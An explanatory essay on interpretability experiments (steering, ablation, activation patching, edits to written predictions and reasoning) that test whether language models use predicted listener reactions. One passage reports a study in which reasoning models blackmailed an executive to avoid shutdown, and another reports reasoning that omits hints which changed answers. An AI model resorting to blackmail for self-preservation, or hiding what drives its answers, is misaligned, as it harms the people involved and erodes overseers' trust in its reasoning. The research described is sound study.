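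Even if a steering experiment passes every control and the vector does represent "this listener is sensitive", the hypothetical forecasting model and rule model would respond to it in the same way. Steering a trait such as education, or a want such as emotional support, therefore can't distinguish the two models.

A probe for predicted reactions needs labels that depend on both the wording and the listener. Suppose the model reads past exchanges with a baker, followed by a draft reply that contains either "dense" or "heavy". Half of the bakers are hurt by "dense" but don't mind "heavy", and the other half react the opposite way. The probe has to predict whether this draft will hurt this baker. Knowing only the baker or only the word leaves the odds at 50:50, so a classifier that adds up evidence from separate words would perform at chance. Accuracy above chance would require the model to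 have combined information about the baker with the word in the draft.

The experimenter could then add the "will hurt" vector at the step where the model either keeps or replaces the word in the draft. If the vector makes the model replace "dense" in one draft and "heavy" in another, and the tone of the rest of the reply stays the same, a general push towards gentleness can't explain the replacements.

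The vector might still encode only the instruction "replace this word". The experimenter could test this by changing the task so that it calls for hurting the listener, for instance by asking for the lines of a cruel judge in a short story. The model should then keep the word if the vector represents predicted hurt, but still replace it if the vector encodes only the instruction.

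## Removing or replacing the internal signal

Adding a "will hurt" vector can make a reply gentler even if the model normally writes gently out of habit. To find out what its ordinary replies depend on, an experimenter has to remove or replace a signal the model formed on its own, then check whether the reply to the nervous baker is still gentle.

### Projection, averages and patches

Projection deletes one direction from the activations *h*. If *v̂* is a direction of length 1 that separates nervous users from calm ones, the edited activations are:

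$$h' = h - \alpha\,(\hat v \cdot h)\,\hat v$$

Setting α = 1 removes the component along *v̂* and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. Values above 1 reverse the component's sign. At α = 5, it becomes −4 times its original value, which amounts to steering the model strongly in the opposite direction.

Even setting the component to zero may not be neutral. Suppose it is normally 5 for nervous bakers and 3 for calm ones. Setting it to 0 moves it well past the value for calm bakers, rather than leaving the model unsure whether the baker is nervous. An experimenter can instead substitute the average over many conversations. If half of them involve nervous bakers, the average is 4, midway between the groups. If only a fifth do, it is 3.4, close to the value for calm bakers.

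Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. Let *a* be the inserted value, *a*₁ the value that the prompt normally produces, and *a*₂ the value from a matched prompt of the opposite kind. The dose is then:

$$\lambda = \frac{2a - a_1 - a_2}{a_1 - a_2}$$

A dose of 1 changes nothing, 0 is the midpoint, and −1 is a complete swap. For the nervous baker, using the two averages gives doses of 0 and −0.6, while setting the component to zero gives −4. Two experimenters who both report "ablating" nervousness may therefore have made very different changes.

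Researchers also replace whole components, such as attention heads, with averages. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so replacing one removes everything it carries about the conversation, possibly including the fact that the cake was dry.

Patching copies activations from a run with a different listener, so the inserted values are ones the model produces. For example, an experimenter could swap the activations at one layer and token between a run where the listener is a nervous baker and a run where the listener is a calm one.

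| Prompt | Activations at the chosen site | Log-odds of a blunt reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nervous | Its own | −0.7 |
| Calm | Its own | 0.5 |
| Calm | From the nervous run | 0.1 |
| Nervous | From the calm run | −0.1 |
| Nervous | From another nervous baker's run | −0.7 |

Changing the baker from calm to nervous lowers the log-odds by 1.2 in total. Inserting the nervous activations into the calm run lowers them by 0.4, so the indirect effect is one third of the total. Removing those activations from the nervous run raises the log-odds by 0.6, half of the total. The two estimates differ because the effect of these activations depends on the rest of the prompt. The last row is a control. If mixing activations from two runs disrupted the model, the log-odds would change there too.

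These are indirect effects through a site in the network, which may carry the baker's nervousness, her predicted hurt and a decision to be gentle all at once. The size of the effect also depends on where the site is. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that copying the entire state just before the output always reproduces the total effect. That state already determines the model's next-word probabilities, so an experimenter who copied it would learn nothing about predicted reactions.

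### Removing cues about who the user is

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, used patching and projection to study how models adapt film recommendations to hints about a user's race, gender or age. GPT-4o wrote 50 sets of matched conversations. In one version the user might mention a Kwanzaa celebration or playground games, and in another they made neutral remarks. No user named their group, and every conversation ended with the same request for five films. Five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered the requests.

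To find the relevant layers, Yan and colleagues patched the last token's activations from the cued run into the neutral one. They kept the layers where this brought the next-token probabilities closest to those of the cued run. They then correlated the distance between the two runs' activations at these layers with how much the recommendations changed. Across the 50 pairs, the correlation reached 0.87 for Llama-3-8B when the cues suggested an Asian user. Cues that suggested a White user didn't significantly change any model's recommendations, and for these cues the correlation with changes in the films' plots was at most 0.34.

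The correlation alone is weak evidence that the model infers anything about the user. A conversation with more distinctive cues differs more from its neutral version, which could change both the activations and the films without any such inference. A user who talks about Kwanzaa may get films about Black Americans because the model continues the topic. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate topic from demographics, and they don't claim that the models first infer the user's group.

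The removal experiment is more informative. It used conversations with cues about two attributes, projected out the average difference between cued and neutral activations for one attribute, and counted the recommended films that GPT-4o associated with that attribute. It tested strengths up to α = 5 on three models. The table shows the change in percentage points for four of the 18 combinations of model, cues and removed direction.

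| Model | Cues in the conversation | Direction removed | Exact removal (α = 1) | Strength with the largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Race and age | Race | −5.9 | −13.0 (α = 4) |
| Qwen3-8B | Race and gender | Race | −1.9 | −9.2 (α = 5) |
| Mistral-7B | Race and gender | Gender | −0.9 | −16.9 (α = 5) |
| Llama-3-8B | Race and gender | Race | −1.7 | −3.0 (α = 2) |

Mistral shows the largest effect at high strength, but exact removal (α = 1) barely changed its recommendations. The 16.9-point fall is therefore mostly evidence of the effect of reversing the signal. At α = 1, films associated with the target attribute became significantly rarer in only three of the 18 combinations, including both Qwen rows. Eleven of the 18 showed a significant effect in the expected direction on the broader measure of how far the films' plots moved.

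The results are good evidence that Qwen's ordinary recommendations depend partly on the removed direction, because a random change of the same size didn't reduce the race-associated films. But the direction wasn't specific to race, since in the conversations with race and age cues, the intervention that cut race-associated films by 13.0 points also cut age-associated films by 10.4. These results don't concern how a user would react to a film, so in the baker example the intervention corresponds to removing her nervousness, not her predicted hurt.

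### Heads that carry flattery through a long reply

Yan and colleagues chose their layers by looking at the next token, which works when a reply begins with a film title. Flattery is harder to locate because it is spread over a whole reply. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (2026), Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues score complete replies instead.

In their sycophancy task, a user asks for a critique of a haiku after writing either "I love this haiku" or "I hate this haiku". The model's replies to the two prompts, one kind and one critical, serve as reference texts. The researchers then run the "love" prompt again with the output of one attention head *Z* copied from the "hate" run, and calculate how much more likely the critical reply is than the kind one:

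$$\mathrm{IE}(Z) = \log P(\text{critical reply} \mid \text{love}, Z_{\text{hate}}) - \log P(\text{kind reply} \mid \text{love}, Z_{\text{hate}})$$

The score doesn't subtract the difference measured without the patch, but that difference is the same for every head, so subtracting it wouldn't change the ranking. The researchers steer the highest-ranking heads and have another language model judge the replies. A steered reply succeeds only if it clearly shows the intended change and is relevant and fluent.

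They compared this ranking with a random choice of heads and with a probe-based ranking, which orders heads by how well their activations distinguish the two kinds of reply. The first three rows of the table give success rates for sycophancy when they added the average difference between the two runs to the chosen heads. The last row also covers the other two tasks, refusing requests and writing in verse, and two other ways of steering. All figures are averages over many steering strengths and numbers of heads.

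| Model or average | Patching | Probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| All models, tasks and steering methods | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

Heads that change the reply when patched were thus better steering targets than heads that only carry readable information, though not in every case. With one of the other steering methods, heads chosen by probes did better on SOLAR's sycophancy (0.61, against 0.46 for heads chosen by patching).

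Sycophancy was also easy to change by steering almost any part of the model. Steering a random 3% of the attention heads could reach a 100% success rate on the original prompts, so success on those prompts is little evidence that the chosen heads are special. On a different set of prompts, where experts share their opinions, the success rate was only 10% to 30%.

The researchers also tried ranking heads by the effect of setting each head's output to zero. Steering the heads they found this way succeeded 26% of the time, about as often as steering random heads. Zero may be too unnatural a value to give a useful ranking, or other heads may have compensated. The heads whose removal has the most effect may also differ from those that are best for controlling the model.

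The two prompts differ in whether the user loves or hates the haiku. A user who loves it will probably be disappointed by criticism, so some of the patched heads could carry a predicted reaction. But the words "love" and "hate" also set a tone that the model can continue without predicting the user's reaction, and the heads may carry only that tone.

### Damage and incomplete removal

Removing a signal may damage the model so much that it can no longer write gently. Yan and colleagues checked for general damage with 500 exam questions. Accuracy fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points at α = 1 and 2.8 at α = 5, but exam questions don't measure tone. A closer check in the baker's case would be to tell the edited model explicitly to be gentle. If it follows that instruction and still mentions the dry crumb, it can still write a gentle critique.

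Projecting out a random direction is a weak control, because activations usually have only a small component along it, so removing that component changes very little. Yan and colleagues therefore repeated the test with random changes as large as the real ones. At α = 5, these also shifted the films' plots, so part of the effect on plots at high strength comes from disturbing the activations in general.

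Removal can also leave much of the signal behind. A direction averaged over many conversations contains only what they have in common, and much of the signal was specific to each conversation. When a conversation had two kinds of cue, Yan and colleagues could largely reconstruct its activation difference from the differences that each cue produced in the same scenario, with a fit of 0.65 out of 1. The fit was only 0.10 when they used differences from another scenario. The model may also store the information at other layers and tokens, or recompute it later from the baker's message, which is still in the prompt.

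To check whether the edit removed the signal, an experimenter can train a new probe on the edited activations. Reusing the old probe isn't enough, since it may fail only because the edit removed the direction it uses. Yan and colleagues say they did not test whether a probe could still recover the user's group. The experimenter can also ask the edited model how the baker would take the word "dense". If it still answers correctly, the model still has the prediction or the means to make it.

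### Components that compensate

Other parts of the network may make up for what an experimenter removes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another increased its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured this compensation for single attention heads on ordinary text. For example, if a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the network have made up 0.3.

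Models of many sizes have been found to compensate when an attention head's output is removed, but the compensation is incomplete and varies greatly from token to token. Some of it, possibly 30%, comes from a routine step that rescales the activations to a standard size. Removing a head's output usually makes the total activation smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what remains.

Ahmad and colleagues asked whether the compensating parts switch on only after a removal or were already at work. Four models judged whether statements were true or false, and the researchers gradually changed the strength of one or two internal signals that carried about half of the verdict. They then measured the contribution *E* of 81 directions in later parts of the networks and fitted a straight line for each:

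$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

λ is the dose, "own" is what the direction contributes at the midpoint, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. For 68 of the 81 directions, γ was reliably different from zero, and for 52 of those it was negative. These 52 are counterweights, which push against the main signal in the unedited model and push less as that signal weakens. The straight lines also predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well. All 81 directions were linked to words for truth or falsehood, so counterweights may be less common among directions linked to other words.

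In the baker example, suppose predicted hurt directly adds 1.5 to the log-odds of a gentle reply, but removing it lowers them by only 0.6. If a counterweight subtracts 0.9 whenever the model predicts hurt, then 0.6 is the prediction's correct overall effect. If instead a backup adds 0.9 only once the prediction is gone, then 0.6 understates the prediction's normal effect, which is 1.5. Reducing the signal in small steps can tell these cases apart, because the log-odds follow a straight line with a counterweight but bend when a backup switches on. Removing the suspected backup along with the signal can also distinguish them.

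### Patches that open an unused pathway

A patch can also make a signal look more important than it is. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how this happens when researchers patch only one direction *v* (of length 1) within the activations:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{calm}} + \big(v \cdot h_{\text{nervous}} - v \cdot h_{\text{calm}}\big)\,v$$

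Suppose the first of two numbers in the activations records the baker's nervousness, but no later layer uses it. The second would make the reply gentler, but it is always 0 in ordinary conversations. The activations are (4, 0) for the nervous baker and (0, 0) for the calm one. If *v* points equally along both numbers, the formula changes the calm baker's activations to (2, 2). The second number is no longer 0, so the reply becomes gentler, and *v* appears to carry nervousness to the reply even though the model never uses this pathway in ordinary conversations. Copying both numbers instead gives (4, 0) and leaves the reply unchanged.

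Makelov and colleagues found what they consider a real case of an interpretability illusion in GPT-2. A direction in one layer seemed to encode the order of two names in a sentence, although earlier work indicated that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They argue that such illusions should be common.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion". They show that the proposed test for illusions also flags directions that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. In a small network that copies its input, the obviously correct direction loses 80% of its effect under the test. They also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because patching the suspect directions produced the intended name in at most 4.2% of cases. In their view, such effects are facts about how a network represents information,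 and a good method should discover them.

Part of this disagreement is about what a patch should establish. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathways" for parts of a network that are inactive on natural inputs but influence behaviour under an intervention. A hidden pathway is a genuine finding if the aim is to learn what a network can do, but it would be misleading in the baker's case, which concerns what the model does with ordinary messages.

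Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models to test how well researchers can detect them. Checking whether the patched activations looked unusual hardly helped. On a pronoun task, patches that worked through a planted pathway tended to look more natural than the others. A better test was holding later neurons within the range they show in natural runs with the same output and checking whether the patch's effect disappeared. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this test scored at least 0.82 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their natural range. When only the combination of neuron values was unnatural, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

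In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on neurons outside their natural range. This supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about how often the problem arises, although the test misses pathways that stay within the range. The risk is greater when researchers train a direction to produce an effect. Distributed alignment search, a method of this kind used in *RAVEL* (2024), learns which part of the activations to exchange. When Liu and Chen barred it from using the directions that carried the information, it could still find patches that worked. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of these successes on a grammar task depended on neurons outside their natural range.

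As a reference point, Tanyel and Ayvaz propose patching the whole state at the same site. In one small model, a learned direction moved the verdict on a film review three times as far as replacing the entire review did. Most of this kind of excess disappeared when they trained the method to match the effect of replacing the input instead of maximising its own effect. A larger effect from part of the state than from the whole is therefore not stronger evidence. In the example with the two numbers, the comparison would have exposed the problem, because patching the whole state had no effect.

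### When removal changes nothing

Suppose that after the edit, a new probe finds no trace of the predicted hurt and the model can no longer say how the baker would take "dense", yet its reply is as gentle as before. The prediction could still matter in the unedited model if a habit or a backup takes over once the prediction is removed. The model may also predict her reaction in one place when it answers a question about her and in another when it writes to her. In that case, the experimenter has removed only the prediction used to answer the question.

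A positive control helps check whether the experimenter removed the right signal. The experimenter tells the model to choose whichever word will hurt the baker least, which requires it to predict the baker's reaction while writing. If the removal ruins this choice but leaves the ordinary reply unchanged, the experimenter is less likely to have removed the wrong signal.

How much a null result shows depends on its margin of error. If the baker's nervousness changes the log-odds by 1.2 and the removal changes them by 0.0 ± 0.1, the removed signal had little net effect on those replies. If the margin is ± 0.8, the experiment could have missed more than half of the total effect. An unchanged gentleness score also doesn't rule out a change in a particular word.

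### Patching the reaction to one wording

The most direct experiment would change the model's prediction of how the baker will react to a single wording, without changing her traits. The two prompts with the sister's note are a good starting point because they differ only in what the baker's laughter at "dense" and her silence at "heavy" mean.

The experimenter runs the model on the prompt where "dense" pleases the listener, and patches in only the predicted reaction to "dense" from the other run. Suppose the model works like the forecasting model, with a weight of 2 on predicted reactions and no prior preference between the words. It predicts 0.8 for "dense" and 0.2 for "heavy", so the log-odds of "dense" are 1.2 and it chooses that word 77% of the time. After the patch, both predictions are 0.2 and the chance of "dense" falls to 50%. Patching both predictions, which are reversed in the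 other run, would lower it to 23%. A general push towards gentleness would not produce this pattern unless it favoured one of the two words.

The experimenter could find the right activations by running distributed alignment search on questions instead of replies, because training on the replies could create the effect the experiment is meant to detect. Patching the part of the activations the search finds would have to change the model's answer about "dense" without affecting its answers about "heavy", the baker's nervousness or her experience. The experimenter would then apply the same patch, with no further training, while the model writes to the baker.

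The interventions by Yan and colleagues and by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues provide a partial test, since they alter internal signals linked to the user and measure the reply. But those signals concern the user's background or opinion, and would be the same whichever wording the model was considering. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, in *Preference Heads in Large Language Models*, hypothesise that a few attention heads encode a user's preferences in style and topic and influence what the model writes. These heads would be a reasonable place to look for predicted reactions, although a user's preference for soft wording is not itself a prediction of how they will react.

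The sister's note stays in the prompt, so the model can recompute the original prediction from it after the patch. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, two film reviews differed in two words, and patching the activations at either word moved the answer only about half as far as patching the whole layer, because the model could still use the other word. The experimenter may therefore have to patch many tokens at once. A patch close to the output may copy the decision to avoid "dense" along with the prediction. Asking for a cruel judge's lines would help to separate the prediction from the decision here too.

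If researchers can't isolate the prediction, they may have to estimate its effect indirectly. In *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024) introduce a method called indirect intervention for mediators that can't be changed directly. They developed it for models that infer a user's background and tailor their replies to it. To use it for predicted reactions, researchers would still need to make assumptions about the other ways the prompt affects the reply.

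The hardest obstacle is that the model may never represent its candidate replies separately. It writes one token at a time and needs only a score for each possible next token. The note could lower the score of "dense" through a single comparison, such as "heavy is better for her", with no separate estimate for each word, so there would be nothing to patch for "dense" alone. Asking the model about "dense" doesn't settle this, because the question may prompt a prediction that the model would not otherwise have made. Listing both candidate replies in the prompt would give the model a place to represent each reaction, but the model might use these predictions only when choosing from a list, not when writing a reply.

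## Systems that write out the predicted reaction before replying

Some systems write down a predicted reaction before they reply, so experimenters don't have to find it inside the network. Suppose an assistant drafts a message to the baker, writes that she will probably answer "Dense? Then I'm not entering on Saturday", and revises the draft. With only a text editor, an experimenter can delete that sentence, change it or replace it with one from another conversation, leaving the baker's message, the draft and the network unchanged. The replacement pairs one baker's prompt with another baker's predicted reaction, which is the combination needed to measure an indirect effect.

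The edit affects only the written prediction. The model may still form another one internally from the baker's message.

### Draft, predict, revise

Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, trained a system of this kind. The assistant is Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, plays the user and knows things the assistant doesn't, such as the answer to a maths problem or the full requirements for a program. In each round, the assistant can ask a question, submit its last draft or write a new one. A new draft goes through a loop that the user doesn't see:

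1. The assistant writes a draft.
2. It writes the reply it expects from the user, in the user's own voice.
3. A fixed set of word rules reads the predicted reply, and nothing else, and labels it satisfied or unsatisfied.
4. If the label is "unsatisfied", the assistant writes another draft, with the earlier draft and the predicted reply still in its context. After at most three revisions, the user sees the result.

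The rules look for question marks and phrases such as "wrong", "still" and "could you". They labelled 95.6% of the simulated user's replies to incorrect maths answers as unsatisfied, and 19.6% of its replies to correct ones. Zeng and colleagues derived the rules from these same replies, so they may be somewhat less accurate on new ones.

The predicted reply controls whether a revision happens. If an experimenter changed it from "This is still wrong" to "Perfect, thanks", the program would show the draft instead of asking for another. We know this from the code, without any experiment. But the code uses only the reply's label. "Could you not call it dense?" and "Could you drop the part about the oven?" both trigger a revision, and nothing in the code ensures that the next draft makes the requested change.

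The assistant might ignore the content of the predicted reply and just try again. Its instructions for maths and writing say that it gets an extra turn to improve the draft when the predicted reply points to a problem, so the extra turn implies that something was wrong, regardless of the prediction's content.

### What training on predictions adds

Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the assistant while also training it to predict the simulated user's replies. The reinforcement learning rewarded conversations that ended in a good result, with a small penalty for the user's effort. For drafts the assistant didn't send, the researchers asked the simulated user afterwards how it would have replied, which would be hard to do with real people.

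They then removed the second signal and trained again. The table gives the scores with their standard errors. The maths score is the percentage of conversations that reached the right answer, and the coding score is the percentage of tests the program passed. The writing score measures overlap with a reference document on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task | Effort penalty | With prediction training | Without it |
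|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Yes | 79.6 ± 1.7 | 77.8 ± 1.8 |
| Coding | Yes | 51.1 ± 3.1 | 47.0 ± 3.1 |
| Writing | Yes | 19.1 ± 0.5 | 18.0 ± 0.4 |
| Maths | No | 82.2 ± 1.6 | 77.2 ± 1.8 |
| Coding | No | 54.4 ± 3.2 | 48.1 ± 3.2 |
| Writing | No | 19.2 ± 0.4 | 18.1 ± 0.4 |

Prediction training gave higher scores in all six comparisons, but the differences were small. With the effort penalty, the differences in maths and coding are smaller than their standard errors (about 2.4 and 4.4 points, if we treat the two sets of scores as independent). Without the penalty, the differences in maths and writing are about two standard errors. Both versions worked on the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could be more precise. But the training settings list a single random seed, and a second training run might have given a different gap.

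Even a large difference would not show that the assistant uses its predictions, because the version without prediction training goes through the same loop and also writes a predicted reply to each draft. Its predictions are just less accurate. On coding, they scored 12.8 out of 100 for word overlap with the user's actual replies, compared with 43.8 after prediction training.

The better scores could come from revisions guided by better predictions, or from what the assistant learned in training. The simulated user knows the hidden requirements, so a model that learns to predict its replies also learns what such requirements tend to be, and may write better first drafts. Zeng and colleagues found that in maths, an assistant with prediction training improved its answers more between the first draft and the version shown to the user. This fits the first explanation better, but a model that has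 learned when a user will object to an answer has also learned to recognise wrong answers, and might correct them without using the prediction it wrote.

The predicted replies also differ from the baker's case because they mostly concern errors and missing requirements, so predicting that the user will object is often close to predicting that the answer is wrong. Predicting that a correct remark will hurt somebody is a different task. Zeng and colleagues haven't yet tested the system with human users.

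### Exchanging the predicted reply

The missing experiment is to insert a false or unrelated prediction while the system runs and see whether the revision changes to match. In an invented example, the draft to the baker calls her cake "dense" and recommends ten minutes less in the oven. The experimenter replaces the predicted reply and forces a revision every time, so that the word rules can't cause any difference.

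| Predicted reply in the context | Revisions that drop "dense" | Revisions that drop the oven advice |
|---|---|---|
| She objects to "dense" | 80% | 15% |
| She objects to the oven advice | 30% | 65% |
| She complains about a tax form | 35% | 20% |
| None | 35% | 20% |

The last row shows the effect of a second attempt alone. Changing which remark she is predicted to object to shifts the share of revisions without "dense" by 50 points, so the content of the prediction guides the revision. If the share were the same in all four rows, the revisions would not depend on the prediction.

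A positive result could still come from the assistant following instructions, because the system formats the predicted reply as a message from the user, and "please don't call it dense" is a request. To test this, the experimenter could insert a reaction that requests nothing, such as "Ha, dense!", and reuse both versions of the sister's note. The old conversations would be left out so that only the inserted prediction connects laughter with "dense". If the assistant keeps the word when laughter means that the baker is pleased and drops it when laughter means that she is hurt, it is treating the sentence as a reaction and interpreting it.

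A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the assistant may have good reason to distrust a false prediction. Its instructions for coding state that a predicted reply does not confirm what the user wants. The inserted prediction should at least fit everything the baker has said.

### Edits to checklists

The nearest published experiment edits a different kind of text. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, had 12 models write an intermediate structure before deciding something. In one task, the model marks each item of a grading scheme for a chemistry answer as true or false and then gives a grade. The grade follows from the items by arithmetic, so when the researchers flip an item, only one new grade is correct. They count a model as faithful on a case only if its decision matches its own structure before the edit *and* the edited structure afterwards:

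$$F_{\text{strong}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,C(m_i)=y_i \;\wedge\; C(m_i^{*})=y_i^{*}\,\big]$$

Here *m* is the structure the model wrote, *m\** is the edited one, *y* and *y\** are the decisions that followed, and *C* is the rule that turns a structure into a decision. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, the model on which Zeng and colleagues built their assistant, and for the largest model in the same family.

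| Model and task | Consistent before the edit | Consistent after the edit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, grading | 63% | 71% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B, fact-checking | 72% | 41% | 31% |
| Qwen3-8B, tracing code | 55% | 35% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B, grading | 83% | 83% | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B, tracing code | 74% | 17% | 16% |

The largest model follows an edited grading scheme well, but it nearly always ignores an edited trace of a program. Somov and colleagues suggest that stronger models don't need the trace because they can work out the program's output directly from the code, which is still in the prompt. A strong assistant could likewise rely on the baker's message and ignore the written prediction.

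Models were also more likely to follow an edit that put an error into a correct structure than one that repaired a wrong structure, perhaps partly because only cases the model found difficult need repair. An experimenter who inserts only false predictions could therefore overestimate how well the assistant would use a corrected one.

Most of the failures disappeared when the models passed their structure to an external tool that computed the decision. The word rules in *Collaborative Theory of Mind* work like such a tool, since they turn the predicted reply into a decision to revise. But the assistant has to make the revision without a tool, so the same failures could occur at that step.

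### Flipping beliefs in a graph

An experimenter can also edit a prediction that the system stores as a number. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (Chen, Cova and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts what people do when a wildfire approaches. A language model reads what a resident has seen and heard, and a statistical model turns this into probabilities for six beliefs, such as "my home would be damaged" or "I might die". The system then predicts the resident's action from these probabilities alone.

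The researchers kept the observations fixed and changed the beliefs just before the system predicted the action. When they flipped strong beliefs (setting probabilities below 0.2 to 1 and those above 0.8 to 0), the predicted immediate action apparently changed in 65% of cases, and the probability of the action moved by 0.29 on average. When they flipped uncertain beliefs, with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, the predicted action changed in 16% of cases, and its probability moved by 0.055 on average.

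Some effect was inevitable because the system has no other route from observations to actions, and the experiment measures its size. The comparison between strong and uncertain beliefs is uneven, because flipping a strong belief moves its probability by at least 0.8, while flipping an uncertain one moves it by only 0.5 to 0.6. The two interventions may also have changed different numbers of beliefs, so the result doesn't establish that strong beliefs have more effect per unit of change.

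The experiment also doesn't show that the meaning of each belief matches its label. The system's beliefs correlated only modestly with those that residents reported in a survey (0.18 to 0.41). When Chen, Cova and colleagues removed the term that ties each belief to its label, all six correlations became negative, yet the system still predicted 87% of immediate actions correctly, compared with 84% before. A variable called "I might die" could therefore control the predictions while representing something closer to the opposite. A predicted reply in words is easier to check, because researchers can compare it with the user's actual reply. The system also forecasts what other people will do and doesn't choose any words of its own, so it is only an example of how to run the intervention.

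### Sentences in free-form reasoning

Many current models reason at length before they answer, with no set place for predicted reactions. If the reasoning about the baker contains "she'll be upset", that sentence may decide the tone of the reply, it may be redundant because other sentences carry the same information, or it may be decorative, with no influence on what follows. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, a 2025 paper, uses the term "decorative thinking" for steps with minimal causal effect on the answer, and measures that effect by slightly changing the numbers in a step.

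If deleting the predicted reaction doesn't change the reply, the prediction may repeat information found elsewhere in the reasoning, or it may have no influence. A single deletion can't show which. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that interventions on single steps rarely had a meaningful effect, and attributes this to redundancy. The prediction may also come too late to affect the reply. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends, and that later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

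Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, developed a better test. For the baker, it would work as follows:

1. Cut the reasoning just before "she'll be upset".
2. Let the model continue from there many times.
3. If the idea comes back later in different words, cut and continue again, until it stays away.
4. Compare the replies with those that follow when the sentence is present.

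One experiment applied this method to a scenario in which an AI system learns from company emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Four reasoning models sometimes blackmailed him, and their reasoning included statements about their own survival. These statements were the easiest kind of sentence to get rid of. Keeping them out barely changed the outcome, even though they look like the motive. The divergence between the outcomes with and without them was about 0.001 to 0.003. If two outcomes were equally likely, a divergence of 0.002 would correspond to a shift of about three percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect.

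Macar and colleagues don't treat this as definitive evidence about the models' motives, since the text may not reflect everything inside the network. The third step also selects continuations in which the baker's feelings never come up again. These may differ in other ways, such as being more technical, and that could change the reply too.

Another of their experiments is directly relevant to swapping predicted replies. They tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubts or ethical concerns. Sentences they wrote themselves, or took from other models or contexts, had almost no effect. Sentences with the same meaning that the model generated at that point had much larger effects, and some kinds stopped the blackmail completely. A handwritten prediction of the baker's reply might therefore fail because it looks out of place. It would be better to have the assistant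 predict her reply many times, then select versions in which she objects to "dense" and versions in which she objects to the oven advice.

### Reasons that the text leaves out

A prediction about the baker's feelings may have influenced the reply even if the reasoning never mentions them. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. The average rate was 53.9% when the hint was a user's own opinion.

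These percentages depend on the method used to decide whether a text acknowledges a hint. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and when the hint was a user's opinion, some of the methods agreed hardly more than chance. A hint in the prompt is also easier to report than a prediction the model formed itself. Still, the figures show that written reasoning can leave out a real influence, much as the probabilities that models reported in the medical experiments left out part of what guided their decisions.

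Written reasoning can carry an influence that it never mentions. Macar and colleagues studied cases where a model saw a hint, such as "a professor thinks the answer is B", but didn't mention it in its reasoning. They copied the opening sentences of that reasoning under the same question without the hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint had biased many small steps, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider.

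An experimenter could try the same transplant with the baker, taking reasoning the model wrote for a baker who would be hurt by the word "dense" and keeping only the passages that mention neither her nor her feelings. Those passages would then go into a conversation with a baker who wouldn't mind the word. If the model then avoided "dense", the description of the first baker would have influenced the reply through reasoning that never mentions her. That influence might be a predicted reaction, but it could equally be a habit, because the transplanted passages carry the effects of everything that shaped them.

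### Testing the tests on systems with a known answer

Nobody knows whether predicted reactions shape a real model's outputs, so researchers can't tell how often any of the other methods is wrong. A system that writes out its prediction can help, because its builder decides what the prediction does.

Researchers could build two kinds of program around the same language model, as working versions of the forecasting model and the rule model. Both would predict the baker's reply to a blunt draft. The forecasting program would send a gentle draft if the predicted reply is unhappy, while the rule program would ignore the prediction and send a gentle draft if her message contains an apology. Other researchers would then apply a test, such as a listener swap, without knowing which program they have. A false positive occurs when the test classifies a rule program as using its prediction, and a miss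 occurs when it classifies a forecasting program as not using it.

Knowing both rates makes a result on a real model easier to interpret. Suppose a test flags 80 of 100 forecasting programs and 30 of 100 rule programs. If half of all real models use predicted reactions, a flagged model has a 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15) = 73% chance of being one of them. If only a tenth do, the chance is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.27) = 23%. The trials should again include unusual listeners, such as a nervous baker who prefers bluntness.

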